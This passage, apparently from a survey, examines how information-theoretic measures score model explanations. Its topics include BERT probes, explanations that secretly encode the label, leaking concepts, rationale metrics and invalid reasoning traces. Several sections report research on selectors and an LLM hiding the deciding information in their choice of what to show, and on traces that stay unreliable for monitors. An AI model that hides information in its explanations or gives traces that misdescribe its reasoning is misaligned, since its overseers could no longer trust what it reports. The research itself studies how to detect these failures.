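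Foresti and colleagues found that no method was best in every case. KSG and similar methods were the most accurate for variables with few dimensions, while MINDE worked better for large amounts of information in many dimensions but needed more data. They also argue that any method that assumes nothing about the distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information. For example, if X is a random point on a line and Y records which of n equal segments it falls in, the information is log n, and a sample of fewer than n points must miss at least one segment.

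### The dispute over probes

The probes that researchers train on a language model's internal codes show how hard these estimates are to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's codes carry as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. They then asked how much more of this information the codes carry than a control that depends only on the word. One control was fastText, which gives a word the same code in every sentence. The other started with a random code for each word and adjusted it during training.

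BERT's codes determine the word, so the true gain over either control is a conditional mutual information, which cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this gain by subtracting the BERT probe's loss from the control probe's loss. For each probe, they trained 50 networks and kept the one that did best on validation data.

| Property and language | Entropy, in bits | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Loss with random starting codes |
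|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Parts of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Parts of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Parts of speech, Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

Their conclusion that BERT has at most 12 per cent more information than the control comes from the first row. The gain over fastText is 0.55 bits, or 12 per cent of the 4.48 bits of entropy. But fastText had left only 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and BERT removed more than half of it. Whether the gain seems small therefore depends partly on whether it is divided by the total entropy or by the uncertainty that fastText left.

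The Turkish and Tamil rows show how large the errors can be. For Turkish, the estimated gain over fastText is −0.13 bits, but the true gain cannot be negative, so the BERT probe's error must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. An error of the same size in the other direction would explain most of the 0.16-bit gain for English parts of speech, although the English probes had about five times as much training data.

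The two controls differ even more: in Tamil, the loss was 1.10 bits lower with fastText than with the other control. Both depend only on the word and in principle identify it, so they should carry the same Shannon information. But the fastText codes reflect patterns in a large amount of other text, so the probe could learn from them with only about 6,000 labelled words. Almost all of the measured difference therefore reflects how easily a probe can learn from the codes.

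Pimentel and colleagues conclude from their theory that measuring mutual information perfectly would reveal nothing about how BERT differs from other models whose codes lose no information. With perfect probes, the gain over the word alone would equal the information that the sentence adds to the word, which is a property of the language and would be the same for all such models.

Defenders of simple probes reply that they were always interested in how easily information can be extracted. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that a good probe should do well on the real task but badly on a control task in which each word has a random label. A probe that can learn the random labels might also have memorised the real ones. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language. But they accept that simple probes can reveal how a model arranges its information.

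Pimentel and Cotterell compare ease of extraction by plotting Bayesian mutual information against the number of labelled examples. If a probe predicts well after 100 examples with one model's codes but needs 10,000 with another's, the curves differ even if they end at the same height. With all the English data, codes from ALBERT, a relative of BERT, made the most information available. This approach seems better suited to comparing models because it measures ease of extraction, which is what varies between them. A probe's success is still poor evidence of how much Shannon information the codes contain, as Pimentel and colleagues argued.

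### How to read a gain from an explanation

The same reasoning applies when researchers add an explanation to the input. Suppose a predictor's loss on new cases is 0.75 bits with X alone and falls to 0.65 bits when they train it on X and E together. The usable information for that kind of predictor has risen by an estimated 0.10 bits. This does not show that I(Y;E|X) is above zero, because

fall in loss = I(Y;E|X) + D(X) − D(X,E),

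where D(X) and D(X,E) are the predictor's errors without and with the explanation. The fall may come entirely from a smaller error.

For the medical test, H(Y|X) is 0.610 bits. A predictor with a loss of 0.75 bits has an error of 0.14, and an explanation that lowers the loss to 0.65 could do so by reducing the error to 0.04. The explanation might only state the chance of illness at each score, which would give an ideal reader no new information. If H(Y|X) were 0.75, the predictor would already have been perfect, and the explanation must have added at least 0.10 bits of new information.

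To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether H(Y|X) is above 0.65. The first predictor shows only that it is at most 0.75. We can estimate H(Y|X) by counting how often each label occurs with each input if the same inputs occur many times, as with the four test scores, but this usually isn't possible for images or text. How the explanation was made is often better evidence. If a program wrote it using only X and independent randomness, I(Y;E|X) is zero and all of the gain comes from better use of the input. If someone who knew the label wrote it, part of the gain may be leaked information.

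Gains in accuracy need the same caution. If accuracy rises from 75 to 80 per cent, the Bayes error from X alone may already have been 20 per cent or lower, so 80 per cent accuracy may have been possible from X alone. The gain also has to be larger than chance would produce. If the change in loss varies between cases with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average change has a standard error of about 0.03 bits with 1,000 test cases. With 100 cases the standard error is 0.10 bits, as large as a gain of 0.10 bits.

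Finding no gain is not conclusive either. The colleague's opinion adds 0.016 bits to the score, which a small test would miss. An encrypted note could contain the diagnosis without lowering the loss of any predictor that cannot decrypt it.

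## Experiments with trained models as readers

Researchers often grade explanations by training a reader model to predict the label Y from the explanation E, with or without the input X. The better the model predicts Y, the higher the explanation's grade.

The grade estimates how much information E makes usable for readers of that kind. To study the model's prediction Ŷ, researchers can train the reader on the model's outputs instead of the true labels.

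A good grade, like any fall in loss, does not show that E contains new Shannon information. It also does not show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its prediction. For example, a model might recognise enlarged hearts by a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, while its explanation highlights the outline of the heart. A reader could diagnose the condition well from the outline even though the model ignored it.

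### Choosing the most informative part of the input

Some systems also use a reader to produce the explanations. A selector network picks part of the input, such as a few words of a review, and a predictor network guesses the label from that part alone. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the predictor's loss. The goal, called maximum mutual information, is to find the part E, within a size limit, that maximises I(E;Y). Without the limit, the whole input would always be an optimal choice, because by the data-processing inequality no part of it can carry more information about Y than the whole. *Learning to Explain* (2018) used this goal to pick different features for each case.

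One criticism is that the most informative words may be informative for the wrong reason. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) points out that several parts of a text can predict the label well when only one of them is a plausible explanation. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, give the example of beer reviews labelled by how good the beer looks. Beers from good brands tend to both look and taste good, so comments about taste also predict the label.

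Their alternative chooses the part of the input whose removal changes the label's probabilities most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the chosen part E always covers the same features, the average divergence equals I(Y;E|rest), the information about the label that E adds to the rest of the input. Comments about taste then score zero, because they add nothing to the comments about appearance. On six datasets, this method increased the overlap with human-highlighted words by up to 10.4 per cent. This shows that its choices look more sensible to people, but not that they describe how a model works.

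In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) raise another problem: each additional piece of evidence tends to add less information. Suppose three phrases in a review each point to the right label 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first phrase gives 0.531 bits, the second adds 0.211 and the third adds only 0.120. A selector that has found most of the relevant words therefore gains little by finding the rest. But later evidence sometimes adds more, as with an exclusive-or of two bits, where the first bit gives no information and the second adds 1 bit.

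They propose choosing the words that produce the strongest response inside the predictor, because trained networks respond strongly to patterns they have learned and weakly to unfamiliar ones. This method found better explanations than maximizing mutual information on four text datasets and one graph dataset. But if the predictor had learned to rely on a misleading pattern, such as praise for a beer's taste, it would presumably respond strongly to that pattern too.

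### Explanations that encode the answer

A more serious problem is that the selector can communicate the label through its choice of what to show. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let Y equal A. The selector sees all three and shows the reader one of them:

| A (and Y) | What the selector shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The value of B |
| 0 | The value of C |

B and C are noise, so their values give no information about Y. But a reader who knows how the selector works can predict Y perfectly by checking which bit it selected. I(E;Y) is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible value. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because A was an input to the selector. A reader who doesn't know the selector's rule would learn nothing about Y from the explanation and might conclude that B and C matter.

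*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training the selector and predictor together encourages the selector to encode the label in its choice of features. The best solution never shows more than one feature if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the system is penalized for each feature it shows. The selector works out the label itself and communicates it to the predictor through which feature it shows. An image of 28 by 28 pixels allows 784 single-pixel choices, enough to encode about 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits.

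L2X, the method from *Learning to Explain*, showed its predictor one pixel from each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the predictor was still right 96.0 per cent of the time. If every pixel were black or white and all ten digits were equally common, no predictor could be right more than 20 per cent of the time from the value of one fixed pixel.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate reader on random parts of the input. This test, EVAL-X, keeps each feature with probability one half regardless of the image, so the reader can learn how the values relate to the label but not the selector's code. In the example with three bits, the reader would give both labels a probability of 50 per cent. They also built REAL-X, a selector that has to work with a predictor trained the same way.

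| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X (like REAL-X, but trained jointly) | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The figure for L2X is rough because the EVAL-X reader was trained on random halves of images, so its training included almost no single-pixel images. But its measured accuracy would have to be very far off for a single pixel to be a good explanation.

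Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods' explanations on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57, out of four. L2X's own predictor was 75 per cent accurate on these images, but L2X's accuracy under EVAL-X was 54 per cent, little better than guessing.

### Detecting hidden codes

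EVAL-X can still favour a selector that omits an important feature. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, the best predictor of death may be a heart scan if troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector that always shows the relevant image but not the troponin result reveals that result through its choice of image.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in a way that covers this case. A selection s encodes if the fact that the selector chose it changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows the values it shows:

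p(y|x_s, S = s) ≠ p(y|x_s).

Here S is the selector's choice and x_s are the values of the features in s. For the three bits, the right-hand side is always one half, while the left-hand side is 0 or 1.

They measure the amount of encoding as the average mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose s, given x_s. Their test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a multiple of this amount from the EVAL-X score, the average log probability of the correct label. One of their artificial distributions, applied to the troponin example, makes troponin abnormal half the time. The outcome then agrees with the relevant image 90 per cent of the time and is unrelated to the other image. With their multiplier of 20, the scores in bits are as follows:

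| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | Encoding | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin only | −1.000 | 0 | −1.000 |
| Heart scan only | −0.881 | 0 | −0.881 |
| The relevant image only | −0.637 | 0.147 | −3.573 |
| Troponin and the relevant image | −0.469 | 0 | −0.469 |

EVAL-X correctly ranks the complete explanation highest, and Puli and colleagues prove that its highest-scoring explanation never encodes. But if the selector may show only one item, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation highest, while STRIPE-X ranks it last. RemOve-And-Retrain, the benchmark from an earlier section, does worse than EVAL-X because it gives the encoding explanation the best possible score.

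Puli and colleagues also prove that, for any pair of explanations where one encodes and the other does not, STRIPE-X ranks them correctly if the multiplier is large enough. The multiplier needed depends on the pair, so no fixed value is guaranteed to detect every weak encoding. With a large multiplier, small errors in estimating the encoding can also sharply lower the score of an explanation that does not encode.

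In a test with photographs of cats and dogs, a patch of colour determined which of two pictures gave the label. REAL-X, limited to one patch, always selected the relevant picture and left out the colour. Although REAL-X was designed to prevent codes, it produced one when it could show too little. In Jethani and colleagues' own tests on artificial data, REAL-X could show more features and always included the one that determined which others mattered.

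Language models can encode too. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and a movie with another. Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The model had to judge the writer's opinion of the movie and select all the words it had used to decide. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective that was.

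EVAL-X can also be gamed without relying on position. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words from movie reviews by how strongly they were associated with the label a model had predicted. Ten such words gave 83.7 per cent accuracy under EVAL-X, although the method used nothing about the model except its predicted labels. A word such as "terrible" is, on its own, evidence of a bad review, even if it describes the weather in that particular review.

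*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives a condition that rules out all such codes. The probability of showing a set of features must depend only on the values of those features, not on the label or anything hidden. The selector for the three bits violates this condition because it uses A to choose between B and C.

The condition is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition because it also forbids a selector from leaking information about hidden features unrelated to the label. A selector can satisfy it by revealing features in stages, choosing each new feature using only those already visible and never hiding one again. For the patient with chest pain, the selector could reveal the troponin result first and then the relevant image. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that this procedure never leaks.

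### Explaining a chosen label

LIME, SHAP and many other methods score features for one label at a time, so the explanation for "ill" can differ from the explanation for "healthy". *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that such explanations can leak the true label if the explainer uses it.

Suppose half of the patients are ill, and two tests each give the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. An ideal reader of both results is right 80 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 0.540 bits. Suppose instead that an explainer who knows the diagnosis shows only one result, choosing one that agrees with the diagnosis whenever possible. A reader who treats it as an ordinary test result is right 96 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 0.402 bits. One result appears more informative than two because the explainer hides evidence against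 the correct diagnosis.

If the explainer uses the model's prediction instead, the average gain disappears. In this example, the loss rises to 0.722 bits. Jethani and colleagues prove that an explainer without the true label can never achieve a lower average loss than the full input does. Individual explanations can still mislead. When the two tests disagree, the chance of illness is 50 per cent, but a reader who sees only the test that supports the prediction will think the prediction has an 80 per cent chance of being right.

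Their medical example is a discharge note for a patient with a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital. Hiding the word "denies" in "denies chest pain" might make the chance look like 80 per cent. They recommend choosing features that keep the probabilities of all labels close to those from the full input, even if this means showing evidence against the prediction.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

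Concept bottleneck models are supposed to make their reasoning visible. They first predict named concepts, such as the grade of a tumour, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Doctors can check the concepts and correct any that are wrong. But the model usually represents each concept as a number, and the exact number can carry extra information.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a label that is 1 if either of two concepts is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, knowing the first concept gives 0.311 bits about the label, out of a possible 0.811. A model might give the first concept a value of 0.1 when both are absent, 0.3 when only the second is present, and 0.9 when the first is present. Rounding these values always gives the right answer for the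 first concept, so the model looks accurate. But the exact value determines the label, so it gives all 0.811 bits.

This also makes corrections unreliable. If someone notices that the first concept is absent and changes 0.3 to 0, the model may switch to the wrong label, because it was using the 0.3 to represent the second concept.

Parisini and colleagues say that a concept leaks if the model's version of it has more mutual information with the label, or with the other concepts, than the true concept does. Their scores for each kind of leakage predicted well how models responded to corrections, and did so better than earlier measures. The extra information comes from the input, but it makes the concept's name misleading.

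They trace leakage to several causes, including missing concepts and too little training on the concepts. For example, a biopsy may contain clues that a cancer has spread, but no standard biopsy concept describes this, so the model can predict better by encoding the clues in another concept. Training the two stages separately and rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents leakage but can make predictions less accurate. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a list of numbers, are more accurate partly because they leak.

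### Scoring written rationales

Written rationales make leakage even easier, since they can simply state the answer. To measure what a rationale adds, researchers use conditional V-information:

I_V(E→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,E).

B is whatever the reader already has, and H_V is again the lowest average log loss that the rules in V allow.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use a "vacuous" rationale as B, which restates the question and answer as a sentence. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If B were the input instead, the rationale "The answer is the refrigerator" would get an excellent score. They fine-tuned two copies of the language model T5 Large to predict the label, one from B alone and one from B and the rationale being scored. The REV score is the average difference between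 their log losses.

They tested human rationales and rationales generated by another T5 Large model. The questions came from ECQA and CoS-E, two sets of explanations for common-sense questions; QuaRTz, whose questions are about how one quantity affects another; and e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Source of the rationale | ECQA | CoS-E | QuaRTz | e-SNLI |
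|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.794 | 0.242 | 1.392 | 0.075 |
| Model, given the correct answer | 0.781 | 0.405 | 1.370 | 0.008 |
| Model, answer first and then rationale | 0.584 | 0.231 | 1.345 | 0.006 |
| Model, rationale first and then answer | 0.560 | 0.120 | 1.017 | 0.005 |

Some of these results are plausible. CoS-E is known for poor rationales, and many e-SNLI rationales follow a template such as "A implies B". People who rated rationales for 230 ECQA questions also put the four sources in the same order as REV, while two older accuracy-based measures reversed the last two.

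However, B is a restatement that contains the answer, so an ideal reader would have no uncertainty left after reading it, and every rationale would score zero. A score can therefore be positive only if the reader fails to recover the answer from a sentence that states it. The QuaRTz scores suggest that this happened. Two possible answers leave at most 1 bit (0.693 nats) of uncertainty, yet human rationales scored 1.392. The reader given only B must have done worse than random guessing between the two answers, presumably because it had to produce the answer without seeing the options.

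REV also measures support for an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In a test of reasoning by two older language models, LaMDA had a higher average REV score than GPT-3 (0.99 versus 0.92), although it answered only 59 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77 per cent.

### Removing the answer from the rationale

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) use the input as the baseline and try to make the reader ignore leaked answers. They first train a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and treat the words it relies on most as suspected leaks. Another model then rewrites those words to create a version of the rationale for each possible label. Finally, they train the reader on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them.

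Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale is that Chuck Norris is a person and people can ride horses. They also made artificial rationales that leaked the answer, and asked people to rate rationales from four language models on a scale from −1 to 3.

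| Rationale | Without correction | REV | RORA | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 | – |
| Human facts and the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 | – |
| Restated question and answer | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 | – |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.501 | −0.066 | 0.283 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.412 | −0.083 | 0.253 | 2.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.155 | −0.035 | 0.100 | 1.16 |
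| Flan-T5 Large | 0.102 | −0.013 | 0.061 | 0.39 |

Without a correction, an explanation that only states the answer scores 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693 for a yes-or-no question. RORA scores the human-written facts nearly the same whether or not the answer is included, and it scores the answer alone close to zero. REV scores the answer alone highest.

The uncorrected scores already rank the four language models in the same order as humans do, so the order alone is weak evidence for RORA. The results for individual rationales are more informative. RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV, but they still leave most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

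The scores also depend on the reader. The human facts scored 0.115 with T5-base as the reader and 0.381 with the stronger DeBERTa-v3-large. A stronger reader can raise the score by making better use of the facts, but the facts would add nothing for a reader that already knew the answers. Scores from these older readers are therefore weak evidence of how much a rationale would help a current language model.

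Information theory does not distinguish a leaked answer from a reason, because a convincing proof and a bare statement of the answer can both remove all of a reader's uncertainty. RORA separates them on the assumption that a small model can spot leaks but cannot follow reasons. It could therefore penalise a good reason that uses obvious words, or miss a leak that takes some understanding to recognise. It also does not check whether the rationale is true.

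Pawar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 models by changing the input and observing whether the answer changed, so a rationale that states the answer has no advantage. But the test measures whether the rationale describes the model, not whether it helps anyone predict the true label.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The same measure applies to each step of a model's reasoning if B is the question plus all earlier steps, and the total is the sum of what each step adds. Steps generated from the question alone add nothing for an ideal reader who has the question, but they can add usable information for a limited reader.

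A single step's score can be misleading, though. Suppose the answer is the exclusive-or of three bits, A, B and C, and the reader can use only logistic rules. The first step gives the exclusive-or of A and B, and the second combines that result with C. The first step adds nothing for this reader, who still cannot combine the result with C. The second adds 1 bit because it states the answer. Scoring the steps separately would give all the credit to the second, even though the first made it easier for the writer to reach.

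A trace can also lead to the correct answer without being a valid argument for it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. The researchers trained language models with 124 million parameters on valid traces for problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder problems.

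| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, about half of the invalid traces that led to correct answers had no errors in grammar or arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantity or one that was not in the problem. In one of Puduppully and colleagues' examples, a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that uses the number of manatees where it needs the number of glands per manatee still gets the right total, because both are 21. This trace would help a trained reader predict the answer as much as a valid one would.

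Some of the correct answers may be luck. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so only 23 answers are possible, and always answering zero would be right about 15 per cent of the time. But on the hardest problems, at least 30 per cent of the invalid traces led to correct answers, about twice that rate.

Puduppully and colleagues also tested how much the content of the training traces mattered by shuffling the words in a trace's early sentences or replacing the whole trace with one from an unrelated problem.

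| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

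The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, but the traces they wrote clearly helped them. At 15 operations, the model trained with 30 per cent of the sentences shuffled was right three times as often as the model that wrote no trace. A single unreadable sentence makes a whole trace invalid, but these traces could still help because the later sentences were intact and the shuffled ones contained the right names and numbers.

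Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the models trained on traces from other problems still correctly answered 82 per cent of the problems with up to 15 operations. However, the model that wrote no trace was right 88 per cent of the time, so the irrelevant traces did not help. Most of these problems were evidently easy enough to solve without writing anything down.

Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating from such small models to frontier systems. They also did not measure whether the traces were faithful, and a trace's validity does not show whether the model's internal computation was valid or followed the trace. Still, traces became less reliable on unfamiliar problems even though every training trace was valid and the models had no incentive to hide anything, so monitors should not assume that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks will stay reliable on harder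 ones.

A model's trace may look well planned because of the training data. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities a question needs, and took this as a sign of planning, but the training traces also calculated only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, the share of its traces with no unnecessary steps fell from 99.9 to 40.2 per cent at 15 operations. This is close to the share of problems that contained no unnecessary quantities, which was 37.8 per cent.

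## Experiments with people as readers

People usually see only a few examples before they have to decide, whereas a model trained to read explanations learns from many before it is tested. People also bring their own knowledge and habits. The most direct way to measure an explanation's effect on people is to give it to some, withhold it from others, and compare their decisions.

### The value available and the value achieved

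Guo and colleagues use three measures to interpret such experiments, all in units of the decision's payoff.

- The theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that an ideal reader could gain from the input.
- The complementary value, R(X) − R(decisions), is the part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already capture. Researchers record the decisions people make without the explanation, then calculate how well an ideal reader could do by looking only at those decisions.
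- The behavioural value is the difference in average payoff between people who receive the explanation and people who see everything else but not the explanation.

Suppose three doctors diagnose a condition from the test score used in earlier sections, and a correct diagnosis is worth 1. An ideal reader is right 80 per cent of the time with the score and 50 per cent without it, so the score's theoretic value is 0.30 for all three doctors.

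| How the doctor decides | Accuracy | Complementary value | Most that better use of the score could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Diagnoses illness only at a score of 3 | 72.5% | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Thinks that low scores mean illness | 20% | 0 | 0.60 |

The last row shows a weakness of the complementary value. An ideal reader who saw this doctor's diagnoses would reverse them and be right 80 per cent of the time, so the complementary value is zero. But an explanation that corrected the doctor's mistake would raise the doctor's accuracy by 60 percentage points. The measure doesn't reflect this gain because it detects only information missing from people's decisions, not information they use wrongly.

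In the earlier chest X-ray example, the complementary value was about 0.12, the same as the theoretic value, so the decisions captured almost none of the available gain. None of the four kinds of explanation supplied much of the missing information by itself. However, Guo and colleagues, not doctors, generated the decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports. They used blood tests for heart problems to determine who was ill. The rule may have discarded much of what the radiologists knew, so the example is more useful for illustrating the calculation than for measuring what doctors miss.

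### Random highlights and fake hotel reviews

These measures help to interpret the two experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. One comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), which asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A simple classifier labelled 87 per cent of the reviews correctly. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each, and nobody took part in more than one version.

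| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap of the ten words with the most weight | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The groups that saw explanations should be compared with the group that saw the prediction but not the classifier's accuracy. Relative to that group, Guo and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.10 from the heatmap (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.13) and 0.08 from the similar reviews (0.04 to 0.11). But they also estimate a gain of 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) from a heatmap that highlighted words at random.

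A random choice of words gives someone who can read the whole review no information about whether the review is fake or how the classifier works. The gain of 0.07 therefore cannot come from which words the random heatmap highlighted. That leaves about 3 percentage points that the choice of words in the real heatmap could explain, and the two intervals overlap.

The likeliest reason for the gain is that participants followed the classifier more often. Lai and Tan found that participants' answers matched its predictions 78.7 per cent of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4 per cent of the time with the random one. Both rates were higher than with the prediction alone. Suppose people agreed with the classifier equally often whether it was right or wrong. Someone who agreed 78.7 per cent of the time would then be right in

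0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 71.2 per cent

of cases. The heatmap group was right in 72.5 per cent. Its members could have reached nearly the same accuracy just by agreeing more often, without getting any better at recognising the classifier's mistakes.

Another of Lai and Tan's results is consistent with this. Participants followed the classifier more when the experimenters described it as only 50 per cent accurate than when they said nothing about its accuracy. The difference disappeared when the experimenters added that this meant it was correct 5 out of 10 times.

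Participants became more accurate by following the classifier more often because it was much better at the task than they were. If it had been worse, the same persuasion could have lowered their accuracy.

Participants may still have learned something from the real highlights. When Lai and Tan showed the highlights without any prediction, accuracy rose slightly above chance. Participants had practised on three reviews with the correct answers, and one participant remembered that the fake review contained many uses of "my" and "I". Lai and Tan suspect that showing only the highlights might not have helped without this practice. If so, the highlights helped people learn how the label depends on the words, which an ideal reader would already know.

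### Highlights from a model no better than its users

In the other experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people had little to gain from following the AI blindly. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. They chose the reviews so that the AI classified 84 per cent of them correctly, which was close to people's own accuracy. About 100 people took part in each version, and each judged 50 reviews and saw the correct answer after each one. Participants earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by always following the AI.

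The comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its recommendation, so the explanations had to help people who already had more information than the comparison group in Lai and Tan's experiment. On beer reviews, this group was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people without the AI. Guo and colleagues estimate that explanations changed accuracy by the following amounts.

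| Explanation | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the AI's answer | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Highlights for both answers | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Highlights for both answers only when the AI was less confident | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| The same, but with phrases chosen by a researcher | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the −0.02 has an interval that lies clearly on one side of zero.

These small averages can hide larger effects in opposite directions. On beer reviews, highlights for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with written explanations of answers to law school admission questions. On book reviews, however, people who saw these highlights did better than the comparison group when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and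 colleagues suggest that seeing clear mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

People's opinions were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw phrases chosen by a researcher found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was no more accurate than the second.

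Guo and colleagues use the complementary value to help explain why the two experiments had different results. In the hotel experiment, the decisions people made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and the heatmaps and similar reviews contained between 26 and 39 per cent of what was missing. In the sentiment experiment, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what people's decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend testing people without explanations first, to see what information they are missing.

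That seems a sensible check, but two experiments are little evidence that the complementary value can predict an explanation's effect. That measure also cannot predict gains from persuasion, such as those from the random heatmap.

### A simulated auditor

Guo and colleagues ran a further demonstration in which a language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human reader. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The simulated reader saw a text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether the model that wrote the continuation was toxic. The explanations described one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns.

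| Features shown | Change in the simulated reader's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

Three features gave an ideal reader about 96 per cent of the available gain, and further features added almost nothing. But the simulated reader kept improving with the fourth and fifth. The extra features may have made the same evidence easier to recognise, although the improvements were small. This is weak evidence about human auditors, who might respond differently to the descriptions.

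### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers. Guo and colleagues describe it as covering 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

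The analysis compares results with and without explanations across many experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations could have helped in some settings and harmed in others, with the effects canceling out overall, so this does not show that explanations have no effect.

The relative accuracy of people and AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same experimental design for three different tasks, including these two:

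| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

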